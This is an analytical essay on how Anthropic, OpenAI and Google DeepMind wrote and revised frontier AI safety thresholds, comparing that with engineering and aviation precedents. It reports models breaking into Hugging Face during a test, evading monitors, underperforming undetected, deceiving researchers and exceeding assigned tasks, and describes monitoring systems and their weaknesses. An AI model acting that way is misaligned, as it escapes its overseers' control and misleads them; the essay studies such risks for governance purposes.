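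Williams and Freund still had considerable concerns. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that admitting to such risks in a Risk Report would cause less alarm than a pause. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the reports. Anthropic would still set its own goals and grade its own progress, and they thought it could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They were less worried about the loss of the pause commitment itself, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would keep it. Their doubt is a reason to think that removing the commitment changed little in practice, but it also means the commitment had given less protection since 2023 than its wording suggested.

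They also argued that a company that blames collective action problems should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since called for more action, though its position is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes this passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

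### One threshold, reworded four times

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more than most of its others. It is meant to give warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which then speed up development further. If that happened, models might reach Anthropic's other thresholds very quickly.

| Date | Version | What would meet the threshold |
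|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | No separate threshold for AI research |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two levels: AI that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI that can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | AI that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
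| April 2026 | 3.1 | A revised version of the February test, which Anthropic called mostly a clarification |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Either AI that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly comes in large part from automation and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |

The February rewrite removed the lower of the two levels from 2025, which was the ability to replace one junior researcher. A model would have reached that level before it could replace the whole research staff. Under the old policy, Anthropic would then have had to present an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer promises one, although its Risk Reports may include some of the same material. In version 3.4, Anthropic says that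 it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter requirements.

Anthropic explains what it means by a doubled pace with an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much compute and improve their methods enough to get three times as much from each unit, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). More generally, if progress runs at s times its ordinary speed, the yearly increase is 9^s. An 18-fold yearly increase is twice the ordinary one, but it corresponds to an s of only about 1.3.

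Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough either, because a team that writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for training runs to finish.

The result also depends on what counts as an ordinary year of progress. Version 3.0 used a fixed period, 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 compares the current pace with two others: the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. If progress speeds up for some other reason, such as a larger computing budget, the threshold rises. Suppose progress ran at 1.3 times the ordinary speed throughout 2025, about a 17-fold increase for the year. The threshold stays at 81-fold if AI caused the speed-up, but rises to about 300-fold if something else did and the faster pace lasted long enough to count. Whether this year's progress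 meets the threshold can therefore depend on a judgement about what caused last year's progress.

Anthropic made another ruling in July, after its staff asked whether the threshold would be met if the overall pace were constant or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. For example, if a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly increase from ninefold to threefold, but AI's help with research kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace by fitting two years of threefold growth into one (3 × 3 = 9). The overall trend would still show no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because whatever was slowing progress might continue to offset the help from AI, leaving less reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

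This fits the stated purpose of the threshold, but it leaves out dangers that don't require a runaway. A company in that position would already depend heavily on AI systems for its research, which would give those systems many opportunities to introduce hidden flaws. Anthropic covers some of this under a separate heading, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Progress could also accelerate suddenly if the chip shortage ended. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

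### From "very low" risk to a threshold met

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion without other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

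The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and covered models up to 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Because its most concrete tests were saturated, Anthropic relied more on measuring the pace of progress. Scores on other measures were still rising. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

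In the published report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the version it kept private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

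METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that means a 76-fold yearly increase instead of an 81-fold one, a difference too small to measure reliably. The public wording was accurate, but readers could easily have taken "less than 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. The July ruling on constant or slowing progress probably didn't affect the verdict, because Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

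METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports a wide uncertainty range for the speedup, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Applied to the policy's example, that range would mean a yearly increase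 of between 17-fold and 729-fold. The comparison is only illustrative because METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, which is narrower than the "aggregate capabilities" in Anthropic's policy.

Outsiders could check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but hadn't taken part in the study or seen the redacted material. She wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on the published report and the wording of the policy.

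Anthropic's own position changed within about two weeks, through the documents it filed for its planned stock market listing. Zinner compared the versions:

- On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
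- On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, partly because of what it expected from future models, and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The policy allows such a decision because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling. This is reasonable because a benchmark result reflects research done months earlier, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they might check a test score. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen some forecasts, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing them.

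The November decision partly supports Karnofsky's argument about incentives. After Anthropic removed the implied pause, it declared a threshold met without waiting for a model that clearly met it. However, the declaration came five days after METR's findings and appeared in a document for investors, where leaving out an important fact can have legal consequences. Either the findings or the legal risk could have prompted the declaration, whatever the safety policy said.

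When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects and record all critical AI development work, with AI systems checking the records for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. It also plans to examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies and publish its findings, with outside review. It does not promise that research will slow down. Even its promises to delay under certain competitive conditions may not apply yet, because they concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that cross this threshold, and it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not.

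On 30 November the company also voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the waiting period hopelessly inadequate. Amodei described it as an experiment and "a first small step". These measures show that a company can still pause without having promised to, but Anthropic chose their timing and length and is free to end them.

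### The biological safeguards

The biological threshold had a better record. The policy required stricter safeguards for models that reached it, so Anthropic built them. The main ones are classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic activated these ASL-3 protections as a precaution in May 2025 and kept them when it rewrote the policy in 2026. Anthropic says its staff developed the safeguards faster because the policy made them a requirement for launching models.

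Part of the reason ASL-3 lasted is probably that Anthropic wasn't trying to look far ahead. In 2023 it described ASL-3, then the next level up, in detail and left later levels largely undefined. ASL-3 also turned out to be practical for one company acting alone. Even so, Anthropic made the security standard easier to meet just before it took effect.

The threshold's wording has also changed. Under the 2024 wording, help with any single step counted. Version 3.4 refers to help with both creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage, so a model would have to do more to meet the threshold. The change has mattered little so far, because Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the existing protections.

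Anthropic has also improved how it tests the classifiers. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties held between April and September.

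But Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its biological weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its February assessment of the risk, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. Better jailbreak testing would not have found this problem, because it measures how hard the filters are to get around when they are on.

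## What happened when an OpenAI model reached the highest risk level?

Anthropic removed the upper tiers of its policy before it had a model that clearly needed them. OpenAI kept its top level, "Critical", which it had defined in December 2023. In August 2026, it found that a new model called Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had described the dangerous ability years earlier but had never settled what protections such a model would need, and it worked out many of them that summer.

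### The framework of 2023

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company planned to grade each model before and after adding safeguards. A model was Critical for cybersecurity if it met either of two conditions:

- It could find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, of every severity and "across all software projects", without human help.
- It could invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

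OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. If a model reached the Critical risk level, or looked likely to, OpenAI promised to have enough safeguards in place by then to bring its risk rating down to High. Otherwise, it would stop making the model more capable. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

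OpenAI was much vaguer about the safeguards. It suggested giving fewer people access to the weights and running models only in restricted environments, but introduced these measures with the words "This might require".

The framework ends with two worked examples, one of which is close to what happened in 2026. In that example, staff discover a better way of prompting and forecast that a model will become Critical for cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training it until safeguards are in place, repeats its tests every month, and has an outside auditor confirm the results before going further. The plan relies on OpenAI forecasting the ability months before the model has it.

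### The revision of April 2025

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Categories with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
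| Response to a Critical model | Bring the grade down to High or stop capability work | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards; reduce the risk sufficiently during development |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company dropped the Low and Medium levels because it didn't use them in running the process. Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, writing that the lower levels gave people a scale for thinking about how dangerous a model was.

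Dropping Medium also removed the old standard for release. Though that standard was only described in words, an outsider could have checked a model against it. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves the decision to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own senior staff, and then to the company's leaders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay from the time, objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". But it praised the new structure and the attention to misaligned models causing harm inside the company.

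The revision made one part of the cyber threshold stricter on OpenAI by changing what the first condition covered from "all software projects" to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Nobody could plausibly show that a model can break all software, so under the old wording OpenAI could have waited almost indefinitely before declaring that condition met. The new wording still doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

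OpenAI also said that it had not yet written the safeguards for Critical models. In their place in the table of thresholds, it wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard. Under the literal wording, OpenAI could end the halt once it had specified these, even before building them, although a separate rule required it to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. An appendix gave examples of safeguards, but OpenAI warned against treating them as a definitive checklist. It said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical.

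### Persuasion and the clause about rivals

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model counted as Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, after deciding to track only risks that met five criteria, including the potential for severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. It argued that persuasion didn't meet the criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would rely on other measures, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

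In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) found this unconvincing. He agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but thought OpenAI still had to deal with the danger, and he pointed to the company's own description of the Critical level. He has the better argument about that level, because a model that could talk almost anyone into anything could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI had in mind, even if today's political spam does not.

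The subject has partly returned because of the law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet requirements in California and the EU. This framework covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The 2025 revision also added a clause allowing OpenAI to change its requirements in a given area if another company releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

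OpenAI reasoned that such a release raises the risk to everyone and limits what its own safeguards can achieve. If criminals can download a rival's model that writes working attack code, they lose little when ChatGPT refuses to write it. But the more dangerous the rival's release, the easier it is to argue that a second dangerous model adds little risk. Having to stay more protective than the rival also requires little of OpenAI if the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI's clause only permits it to relax its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's promises that depend on competitors can require Anthropic to delay.

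The clause's best protection is that OpenAI must announce a change, but OpenAI may be able to avoid doing so. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are enough, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. A rival's careless deployment could therefore affect that decision without OpenAI formally invoking the clause. OpenAI didn't cite the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra.

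### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical, the highest risk level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI therefore had days of notice, whereas the 2023 example assumed six months.

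OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet a new set of security controls. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks.

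On 18 August, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite.

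According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

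This is strong evidence of the ability OpenAI had described, though the announcement gives only a few examples and the threshold refers to "many" systems. Interpreting "many" loosely was the cautious choice. The UK institute's network test later supported the rating.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

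### Which safeguards came before the finding?

| When | Main protections | What prompted them |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | General duty to reduce risk sufficiently; halt until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards | Planning in advance |
| February to July 2026 | Training to refuse harmful cyber requests, classifiers and account monitoring for public models | The first model treated as High for cybersecurity, and later launches |
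| July and August 2026 | Stronger isolation of risky research work from the internet and other systems; monitoring of training and tests in which capable models use tools | The breach of Hugging Face |
| From 7 August 2026 | Stricter security for Astra work; monitoring whenever Astra uses tools; alignment tests that Astra models must pass before internal use | The finding about Astra |
| By release on 3 September 2026 | Monitoring for unauthorised actions in public use; limited access to advanced cyber abilities; stricter refusals for suspicious accounts | Preparation for release |

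OpenAI attributed Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, so some of the work on its behaviour began before August. But most of the protections specific to a Critical model came after the company thought it might have one.

OpenAI could have written many of these requirements earlier. Isolating risky programs, restricting network access and encrypting weights are fixed precautions that suit almost any advanced model. Some resembled measures OpenAI had listed as possibilities in 2023. Building these safeguards took substantial engineering and delayed research, which is a reason to start early.

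Other protections depended more on experience with capable models. The new monitoring begins with small classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Someone writing safety requirements in 2023 could have required monitoring, but could hardly have designed this system or known how much computing power it would need.

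No one could have known in advance how well the monitoring would work on Astra, either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had asked for evasion. Still, the monitoring, which OpenAI had just extended to every use of Astra with tools, was in one respect less reliable on Astra than on the model before it. A safeguard specified in advance can therefore become less effective as the model improves, even if the developer implements it exactly as promised.

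The 2025 framework called for a way to measure each safeguard and a threshold for counting it as effective. In its September announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no threshold. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's other safeguards would stop some of them. Outsiders can see that Astra improved, but without a threshold they can't tell whether it met a standard that OpenAI had set beforehand.

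### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of the new controls and let the rest continue. It could defend this under the 2025 text because it announced the controls along with its finding, and the finding was only that it "cannot rule out" that the model had crossed the threshold, which is weaker than deciding that it had. By the time OpenAI decided that it had, on 1 September, it believed the safeguards were sufficient.

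Many readers would have expected more from the phrase "halt further development." The order of events also made the promise easy to keep. A company may never face a full halt if it specifies its safeguards on the day it first suspects a model is Critical, and designates the model as Critical only after building them. A rule's author could prevent this by starting the halt when the developer can no longer rule the capability out, and ending it only when the safeguards have passed a stated test.

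OpenAI delayed its largest training run until the end of August and gave up computing power and engineers' time for security. It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused, because the July breach had already forced some of the changes.

### What the July breach changed

In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed the work case by case under tighter controls. In its September account, OpenAI also linked the two-week training pause to this incident.

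The breach showed that OpenAI's safeguards did not cover enough of its activities. The 2025 framework dealt mainly with deployment. For High cyber models, it required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal deployment, but it let OpenAI decide which models to assess during development. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use and its largest training runs, and did not monitor some tests in which models used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do.

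Retrospective tests led OpenAI to believe that the safeguards already on its public models would have prevented the breach. If so, the company had sufficient safeguards but failed to apply them during its own tests. A fixed rule to monitor every advanced model that uses tools would have covered this case without any estimate of the model's ability.

The incident also led OpenAI to create a test that placed decoy targets beside very difficult hacking tasks, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

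OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. In its own account, OpenAI cites both the breach and the Astra finding as causes, and says that together they showed it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. The threshold was based on what a model could do, and the breach showed that OpenAI also needed rules for the places where it trained and tested models.

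### The missing rewrite

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it designated Astra Critical and released it under the 2025 text. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December.

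The delay matters for the other two categories. Under the 2025 text, if a model reaches Critical for biological weapons or AI self-improvement, the response is still to halt until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. A model reaches Critical for self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be improving models by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. OpenAI now has experience securing a Critical model, so it could draft at least some of the missing requirements before it needs them.

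It is also unclear who would do this work. The 2023 framework gave the testing and forecasting to a dedicated preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but the company says the team remains.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's standards did stop one model. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had fallen short in alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

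OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so shelving it had a commercial cost. The decision is good evidence that a company can hold to a safety standard when a finished model fails to meet it. Shelving this model probably cost less than shelving the first Astra would have, since OpenAI already had a powerful model on sale.

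The standard that stopped GPT-6.1 was about the model's behaviour, unlike Astra's earlier Critical rating, which was about its capabilities. OpenAI had raised its requirements for aligned behaviour that summer, after the breach, so this probably wasn't a case of a rule from 2023 or 2025 being strict enough. A recent requirement can still be binding if it is set before the results arrive. But OpenAI has not said what score would have been good enough, so outsiders can't tell how far short GPT-6.1 fell or whether later models will have to meet the same standard.

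### Google DeepMind's top levels

Google DeepMind specifies more of its response in advance, at least for security. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends a level of protection against theft for each of its main misuse and AI research thresholds. The strictest level, for models that could fully automate AI research, corresponds to the second-highest of RAND's five security levels.

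It specifies less in advance for deployment. Its developers choose safeguards for each model and argue in a safety case that the safeguards are adequate. It also describes a level at which a model could undermine human control through reasoning that people can't detect, and says it is still researching what to do about such a model.

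## Why revise requirements after testing?

OpenAI worked out many of its safeguards for Astra after it suspected it needed them, and Anthropic has repeatedly reworded its threshold for automated AI research. Engineers and regulators in other fields also change requirements as they learn more about a product, often for good reasons. The companies' revisions therefore don't show by themselves that the requirements should have been fixed in advance, but those reasons support some kinds of revision much better than others.

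### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem in 1980. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are clear, control is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution cars would cause.

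If Collingridge was right, anyone who writes requirements early will get some of them wrong, and a company that can never change them is stuck with decisions it made when it knew least. He preferred decisions whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct cheaply. If nobody knows what correcting a decision would cost, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice was wrong.

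This advice suits closed AI models better than open-weight ones, because developers can't recall weights once they release them. It also implies that a good time to revise is between training and release, when the developer has test results and no customers depend on the model yet.

However, safety requirements get more expensive to impose as a project advances. A company that waits for test results before settling its requirements has already paid for the training and may have promised customers a launch date, so strict requirements cost it more than they would have a year earlier. Collingridge also thought that competition, and experts attached to an existing technology, made it harder to change course. His dilemma is therefore a reason to write requirements early, in a form that people can correct, rather than leave them blank until the model is finished.

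Some critics deny that there is a dilemma. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that people can adequately address both sides of the problem. Genus and Stirling report a related criticism, that Collingridge's division into early and late stages is too simple because people can also shape a technology midway. This criticism fits AI training fairly well. Developers can test a partly trained model and learn something about its abilities before they have spent the whole budget, although later training may add more abilities.

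### Discovering requirements while building

Software engineers have argued for decades that nobody can write complete requirements before starting work. Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, wrote in 1986 that no software project had ever derived its design, without error, from a statement of requirements, and that probably none ever would. They gave seven reasons:

- Customers don't know exactly what they want and can't explain everything they know.
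- Designers learn many of the facts they need only while building, and some of those facts invalidate earlier decisions.
- A large system has more details than people can fully grasp.
- Outside circumstances change during the project.
- People make mistakes.
- Designers have favourite ideas that don't follow from the requirements.
- Companies save money by reusing software written for something else.

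Parnas and Clements still wanted designers to write the documents that an ideal process would have produced. Designers should start with a requirements document, mark its gaps, and correct it as they learn. The finished documents should read as if the designers had known everything from the start. Parnas and Clements called this "faking" a rational process and compared it to the way mathematicians publish a polished proof without the roundabout steps that led to it. People who maintain a program need to understand it, which doesn't require knowing how its designers arrived at it. Trying to follow the ideal process also brings a team closer to it and gives outside reviewers a standard to compare the project with.

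Parnas and Clements advise that, after a late change, every affected document be rewritten as though the change had been part of the original design. That helps the next programmer, but the advice needs changing for safety requirements, because someone checking a safety promise needs to know what it said before the test results came in. Parnas and Clements also insisted on recording each rejected alternative and the reason for rejecting it, which would preserve part of this history.

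They also thought that every statement in a requirements document should be valid for all acceptable products, regardless of how they are built. This is a useful test of a revision. Correcting a threshold after learning more about how attackers work can pass, since the correction applies to any model, but rewriting the threshold to fit a model the developer has just trained fails.

Nuseibeh (2001), in *Weaving together requirements and architecture*, recommended developing a system's requirements together with its architecture, meaning its main parts and how they connect. He called this method Twin Peaks because he pictured requirements and architecture as two neighbouring mountains. A team starts at the top of both with general statements, then moves back and forth between them, adding detail to each on the way down. The team gives both equal status but keeps its description of the problem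 separate from its description of the solution.

Suppose a team requires that a monitor stop an AI agent before the agent does serious damage. The team designs the monitor and finds that it takes 30 minutes to raise an alert, while the agent could delete a database in seconds. The team then adds a requirement that a person approve any irreversible action. The goal is the same, but the team couldn't have known it needed the extra requirement until it knew how slow the monitor was.

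Nuseibeh thought his method suited projects in which users recognise what they want only when they see it, circumstances change quickly, or developers build with ready-made software. In the last case, developers choose their requirements partly from what the available packages can do. A trained model is similar, because its developer has to examine it to find out what it can do. This is a sensible way to choose a product's features, such as selling a translation service if the model turns out to be good at translation. Choosing a safety standard this way would be dangerous, because the standard would be whatever the model happened to meet.

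Both papers draw mainly on their authors' experience of software projects, so they are good evidence that revision is normal but weaker evidence that it is safe. Nuseibeh made an exception for well-defined problems and strict contractual procedures. In ordinary software projects, the customer can refuse a change that makes the product worse. Most of the people at greatest risk from a cyberattack or a biological weapon are not the AI company's customers, and they have no say when the company loosens a threshold.

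### Special conditions for the Airbus A380

Aviation offers a better precedent, because mistakes can kill hundreds of people and a regulator controls the changes. When an aircraft has a feature that the general rules don't adequately cover, the FAA writes a special condition, a regulation for that aircraft design. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, reports that the Airbus A380 had 32 special conditions.

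Two parts of the US federal regulations govern the procedure, eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* and eCFR's *General Rulemaking Procedures*. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. The general rules in force on the application date normally apply, so the manufacturer knows what to design for. An application for a large aircraft lasts five years unless the FAA allows longer, and a manufacturer that takes too long may have to meet newer rules.
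2. The FAA looks for novel or unusual features that the general rules don't adequately cover. It drafts special conditions that would make the aircraft as safe as the general rules are meant to make other aircraft.
3. The FAA normally publishes the draft and invites anyone to comment.
4. The FAA considers the comments, replies to them, and publishes the final text.
5. The manufacturer submits its design, test reports and calculations. It gets its certificate only if the aircraft meets the general rules and the special conditions, and the FAA finds no feature that makes it unsafe.

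The A380's escape slides are a good example. The FAA (2006) explained that half of the aircraft's escape systems, including all those on the upper deck, were in unpressurised compartments and would get extremely cold on every flight. Some earlier aircraft had one pair of slides in such compartments. The FAA had accepted separate tests for extreme cold and strong wind because it treated them as independent. On the A380, a slide failure caused by cold and wind together could have been much more serious. In August 2005 the FAA proposed that Airbus show that the slides worked in a 25-knot wind from the worst angle after the cold of a long flight.

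Two parties commented. The Airline Pilots Association asked for further tests, including repeated cooling, heat, humidity and driving rain. The FAA replied that an existing rule already required Airbus to deal with these. An individual worried that survival kits stored apart from the life rafts would not be ready after a landing on water, and the FAA said it could handle this under existing rules too. The FAA left the slide condition unchanged, but in a separate condition it accepted a suggestion that the crew should "manage" the stairs between the two decks instead of "control" them.

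The slide condition took effect on 28 August 2006, more than a year after the proposal. Another FAA condition for the A380 took effect on 9 November (FAA, 2006). The European regulator, which certifies aircraft separately, approved the first versions of the A380 on 12 December (EASA, 2023).

EASA had its own special conditions for the A380, and by July 2023 its list had grown to 50. Of these, 38 covered novel features and three covered unconventional uses. The other nine came from experience with other products, including those on fuel tank safety and lithium batteries. EASA marks some conditions, such as those for crew rest compartments, as later than the original certificate. Regulators therefore keep adding requirements after they approve an aircraft, including when experience with another company's product reveals a danger.

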